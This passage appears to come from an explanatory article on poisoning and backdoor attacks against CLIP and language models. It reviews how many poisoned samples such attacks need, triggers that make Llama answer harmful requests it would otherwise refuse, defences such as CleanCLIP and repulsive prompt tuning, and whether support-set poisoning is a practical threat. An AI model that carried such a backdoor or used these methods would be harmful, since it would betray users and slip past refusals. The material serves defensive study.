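Buying domains wouldn't work for ToxicTextCLIP, because the published list fixes the captions. Its attacker has to post the pairs before a developer collects the data, and can't be sure they will be included.

Neither attack needs the victim's encoder. Yao and colleagues crafted captions with one version of CLIP and attacked another with a different architecture. Adversarial support poisoning worked badly on an unfamiliar encoder because it relies on fine noise, and each encoder responds to that noise differently. A false caption avoids this problem because the victim's own training teaches the model the false association. The poison also doesn't have to look innocent, because nobody reads through millions of captions. Carlini and Terzis note that a little random noise is enough to get repeated photographs past a filter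 for exact duplicates.

The pretraining attacker has to act before training ends. OpenAI finished training the original CLIP long ago, so nobody can poison its data now. The birdwatcher is exposed to this attack only if she uses a newer model or a copy of CLIP that someone has trained further.

### The number of poisons or their share?

Larger datasets are harder to poison if an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, but easier if a fixed number of examples is enough, because they draw on more pages that an attacker could control. Carlini and Terzis found early signs that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the percentage. With 300 poisoned images, their backdoor worked equally well whether the dataset had 50,000 images or 3 million, but with 75 it weakened once the dataset grew beyond a million.

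The number of poisons alone explains the results of their targeted attacks less well. Fifteen poisons among 15 million pairs succeeded only 20% of the time, half as often as three among 3 million. If only the number mattered, five times as many poisons should have succeeded more often. The two sets of pairs came from different collections, which may explain part of the difference.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, which earlier research had found to be efficient, though some of the smaller models got half or twice as much. The researchers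 mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained three models for each combination.

Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its prompt. To measure this, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. If perplexity was more than 50 higher with the trigger, the text was noticeably garbled.

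The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a twentyfold difference in their share had almost no effect. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

A second set of experiments continued training an existing model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. The trigger now made the model switch from English to German. The poisoned share varied from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because learning the response takes a certain number of successive updates.

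Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the trigger made the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisons needed. Souly and colleagues fitted the results with

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisons. According to this formula, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 poisons among 1,000 examples and 20 among 100,000. They warn that other formulas would fit the data about as well. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisons to exceed 80%, again with 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

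The Llama experiments leave open whether clean data matters. For every poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal, so the two kinds of example were always equal in number. The extra clean data consisted entirely of harmless questions, which neither support nor contradict the backdoor. Varying the number of refusals separately would show whether they can outweigh the poison.

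The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, also made a large difference. For GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 examples, lowering the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisons needed to exceed 80% from 20 to 90. The number is therefore "near-constant" only for a particular attack and training setup.

### When the percentage does matter

A newer theory deals with the percentage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how much worse a language model gets at predicting clean text when a fraction ε of its training text is corrupted. In their training runs, the relative rise in perplexity roughly followed

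Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where the exponent a was not a whole number, and both C and a changed with model size and training time. This is odd, because in an ordinary smooth model the damage should grow with the square of ε. A small amount of poison moves the model slightly away from its best settings, and near the best settings a small move costs very little.

They explain the exponent with a simplified model, a linear regression on data that contains rare but extreme values. The training procedure caps these values. A higher cap keeps more of the genuine information but also gives the poison more influence, and the best compromise depends on ε. A number q describes how rare the extremes are, and the exponent comes out as

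- q / (q + 2) if the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions
- 2 − 2/q if there are far more examples than dimensions.

With q = 4, for instance, the exponents are 2/3 and 3/2. Cutting the share of poison 100-fold would reduce the damage about 22-fold in the first case and 1,000-fold in the second. A very small share of poison can therefore do much more harm when data is scarce relative to the number of dimensions.

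This is compatible with the result about 250 documents, since Halder and colleagues measure general quality, not whether a backdoor works. As the dataset around 250 poisoned documents grows, their share shrinks and the general damage should too, but the backdoor keeps working. A developer who only monitors general quality would be less and less likely to notice. Whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters more may thus depend on the attacker's goal. An indiscriminate attacker has to outweigh all the clean data, whereas a backdoor attacker teaches the model a response to a phrase that never appears in the clean data.

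### What this means for 25 pictures

The slogan "count, not percentage" doesn't help the birdwatcher much, because in a class of five pictures one poison is always 20% and two are always 40%. Most of the fixed poison counts from the language models are also too large for her support set of 25 pictures. An attacker couldn't fit 50 or 250 poisons into it, and the 17 from the Llama formula would take up about two thirds of it.

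The two measures come apart only if she collects more pictures, and then the classifier decides which one matters. In the earlier example, the heron photograph had an average similarity of 0.80 to the heron pictures and 0.75 to the egret pictures, and a perfect collision had a similarity of 1. If a share s of the egret pictures are collisions, the prototype classifier switches to egret when

0.75 · (1 − s) + s > 0.80

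which means that s has to exceed one fifth. One collision was enough among five egret pictures because the picture it replaced was slightly less similar than average. Among 50 the attacker would need about ten, and among 500 about a hundred. For prototypes the percentage is what counts, and the same is true of FCert, which fails when poison makes up about half of a class.

By contrast, one perfect collision fools a nearest-example classifier however many other pictures there are, because no genuine picture can be closer. A linear probe that fits every label exactly is similarly vulnerable, which is why a single poison among 1,801 images always succeeded in Shafahi and colleagues' experiments. Tip-Adapter lies in between. Other examples don't dilute a poisoned example in its cache, but each additional heron picture adds to the heron score, so the poison has to overcome a larger lead.

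Large networks can memorise a few unusual examples without disturbing the rest of what they have learned, which may be why they resemble the nearest-example classifier here. Most few-shot methods that involve no training average the examples instead. Collecting more pictures defends these methods, as long as the attacker can't supply a fixed share of the new ones.

The theory of scarce data also doesn't settle whether a linear probe on 25 CLIP embeddings is more vulnerable to poisoning, although having about 40 times as many dimensions as examples might suggest that it is. The theory describes what happens as the poisoned share approaches zero, and the smallest nonzero share possible in a set of 25 is 4%.

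### Whether the poison survives adaptation

Poison in a support set usually enters at the last stage of training, so no later training weakens it. A pretraining backdoor has to survive the user's adaptation, and whether it does depends on the attack, the adaptation method and the amount of clean data.

Carlini and Terzis tested linear probes trained on 50,000 clean ImageNet images, about 50 per class. Their targeted attack succeeded against the probe whenever it succeeded against zero-shot classification. The encoder had learned to represent the chosen photograph like images of basketballs, so a probe trained on real basketball images also classifies it as a basketball. Backdoors were less reliable and sometimes worked on zero-shot classification but not on the probe.

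Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) come closer to few-shot practice in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on 500,000 image–text pairs, of which 1,500 carried a trigger and a caption about bananas. They then adapted the poisoned model with 16 clean images per class from ImageNet. The table gives attack success rates. ISSBA uses a faint trigger that differs from image to image. BadCLIP here is the attack by Liang and colleagues, not the prompt attack of the same name by Bai and colleagues.

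| Attack | No defence | CleanCLIP | Linear probe | Repulsive prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 82.69% | 23.79% | 3.05% | 0.05% |
| Blended | 98.52% | 0.25% | 5.52% | 0.02% |
| ISSBA | 60.01% | 15.62% | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| WaNet | 87.18% | 11.10% | 0.65% | 0.03% |
| BadCLIP | 99.83% | 89.70% | 99.70% | 2.76% |

An ordinary linear probe largely removed four backdoors but had no effect on BadCLIP. The probe discards the text encoder, and with it any link between the trigger and the caption. But BadCLIP optimises its trigger for both images and text, and the triggered embeddings are probably so close to those of real banana images that any classifier trained on bananas labels them as bananas.

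The low success rates understate the damage. With the probe, the BadNets patch no longer produced "banana", but only 28% of images carrying it got the correct label, compared with 58% for a clean CLIP model.

If a plain probe weakens the backdoor because it discards the text, methods that keep the class sentences, such as LP++ and Tip-Adapter, may preserve more of it. The experiment doesn't include them. Ordinary visual prompt tuning, which trains extra vectors inside the image encoder and keeps the text encoder, was a poor defence. It lowered attack success only from 95% to 81% in a captioning system built on a backdoored CLIP encoder. Clean images contain no trigger, so training on them can't teach the encoder to ignore one.

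The repulsive version adds a second term to the loss:

loss = classification error + α · (similarity between the new features and the old ones)

Training makes the encoder's internal features as different as possible from those of the backdoored model while still requiring correct classification of the clean images. The encoder can therefore keep only features that help with the task, and responding to the trigger doesn't help. Both encoders' original weights stay frozen, and the added vectors amount to 0.27% of CLIP's parameters. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 61.81%, about the same as before.

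With one image per class, the method brought the success rates of Blended and BadNets close to zero, but it needed eight per class to bring BadCLIP's below 5%. On ImageNet, one image per class is 1,000 images. The smallest dataset in the main tests, OxfordPets, supplied 592 images, so the results don't show what would happen with the birdwatcher's 25.

The other repair methods need far more clean data. Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, use an image-segmentation model to check a poisoned CLIP model's predictions. If CLIP's top prediction is "umbrella" but the segmentation model detects no umbrella, the image probably contains a trigger. This check detected 87% to 90% of the triggered images and identified the labels affected by the attack. The researchers then selected clean image–text pairs based on those labels and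 fine-tuned the model on them.

Attack success fell from 94.60% to 13.87% on a copy of OpenAI's CLIP, and from 99.94% to 9.70% on a smaller model. CleanCLIP lowered it to 17.00% and 10.60%, so finding the trigger first helped only slightly. The repair took 250,000 clean pairs for the large model and 100,000 for the small one. Even the smaller set is 4,000 times the size of the birdwatcher's support set. Anyone with that much trustworthy data could repair the encoder before releasing it, but a few-shot user doesn't have enough.

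The targeted attack in ToxicTextCLIP also survived cleaning, and still worked on 75% of the target photographs after CleanCLIP had fine-tuned the model on 100,000 clean pairs. ToxicTextCLIP's backdoors matter less to the birdwatcher, because they are triggered by words in a search query, and she writes her own class sentences, which won't contain the attacker's phrase.

For language models, Souly and colleagues found that training against the specific bad behaviour worked well. They took models with the language-switching backdoor and fine-tuned them on German questions answered in English. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia the backdoor almost disappeared after 2,000. But the researchers knew which behaviour to train against, which a user who only suspects a backdoor does not. They also cite earlier work in which backdoors in larger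 models survived safety training.

Even if a pretraining backdoor survives adaptation, it can produce its target label only if the user's task includes that class. A trigger meant to produce "banana" can't do so in a classifier for five waterbirds, although it might still cause other errors. An attacker who poisons pretraining data affects many more users than one who poisons a single support set, but has to guess which classes those users will care about.

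### Is support-set poisoning a practical threat?

An attack on the birdwatcher's support set depends on several things going right for the attacker, and some are much more likely than others.

An attacker can poison a small labelled set only if they can reach the source of its data. Wang and colleagues concede that this may not be possible when the set comes from a trusted source, as small sets often do. A hospital that labels 16 of its own scans per disease, for example, has few examples because they are private or expensive, which also keeps outsiders away. An attacker is more likely to have access when the subject is public, such as birds, or when an organisation buys its labels from outside. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but add that researchers have studied this route less than attacks on web data.

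The attacker's pictures also have to be among the few she picks. Suppose there are 10,000 egret pictures online, 100 of them poisoned by the attacker, and she picks five at random. She has about a 5% chance of getting at least one poisoned picture and about a 0.1% chance of getting two or more. For a rare species with only 50 pictures online, five of them poisoned, the chances rise to 42% and 7%. People don't pick at random, though, and an attacker who gets a picture to the top of the search results has much better odds.

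Here the pretraining attacker has a clear advantage, because a developer tries to download everything on the list. A few-shot user who draws on a published list of web addresses can be exposed in a similar way. Carlini and colleagues examined several such lists, and for one of the older ones, a dataset of celebrity faces called FaceScrub, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.61% of the images. If a user then picked five pictures of each of five people at random, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one came from the attacker. FaceScrub publishes a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each image, which would reveal the substitution, but nearly all the download tools the researchers found ignored the hashes.

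The birdwatcher is better placed than a developer to find the poison, because she can look at all 25 pictures. She will spot wrong labels and obvious patches this way, but not a good feature collision. She could also compare the pictures' embeddings and be suspicious of any egret picture that the encoder places among the herons. This check isn't conclusive, because some genuine egret pictures are unusual too. Wang and colleagues suggest that FCert may help with these unusual pictures as well.

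Finally, the attacker needs to know about both the encoder and the target. A public encoder makes the first part easy. The second is harder because the attacker has to post the poisoned picture before the birdwatcher downloads it, and she may not photograph the heron until weeks later. Most experiments leave out this difficulty. A feature collision needs that photograph, or at least similar ones of the same bird. This is feasible if the target is a well-known face, a logo or a picture that the attacker intends to submit personally, but much harder if it is a wild heron that nobody has photographed yet.

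Backdoor and indiscriminate attacks avoid this problem but need more control over the data. A backdoor attacker can choose the trigger in advance, but FLBA got its best results by altering every support image, and someone still has to add the trigger to the test image. An indiscriminate attacker doesn't have to target a particular image, but one bad image among 25 rarely ruins a classifier unless the learner is as fragile as MAML.

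Most of these obstacles disappear when the attacker supplies the entire support set, for instance through a paid labelling service. The attacker then knows all the examples, doesn't depend on the user's choices and can poison as many as necessary. Only getting past inspection and choosing the target remain difficult. An attack on a user who collects single pictures from many websites can succeed, but only with a good deal of luck.

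There is little evidence about real attacks. To check whether anyone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In a dataset of 3 million captioned images, they found one such domain, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found none in copies of LAION-400M downloaded up to August 2022. In the slides for a talk on this research, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) counted about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning and "almost no 'real' attacks".

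Those checks covered pretraining data and are now several years old. They would be hard to repeat for support sets, which users rarely publish, and they relied on having the original images or their embeddings for comparison. A birdwatcher whose classifier confuses a heron with an egret would probably blame the classifier, so a lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence that nobody has tried. However, Wang and colleagues' evidence for the threat comes from laboratory attacks, such as adversarial support poisoning and their own feature collisions, in which the researchers poisoned the support set themselves.
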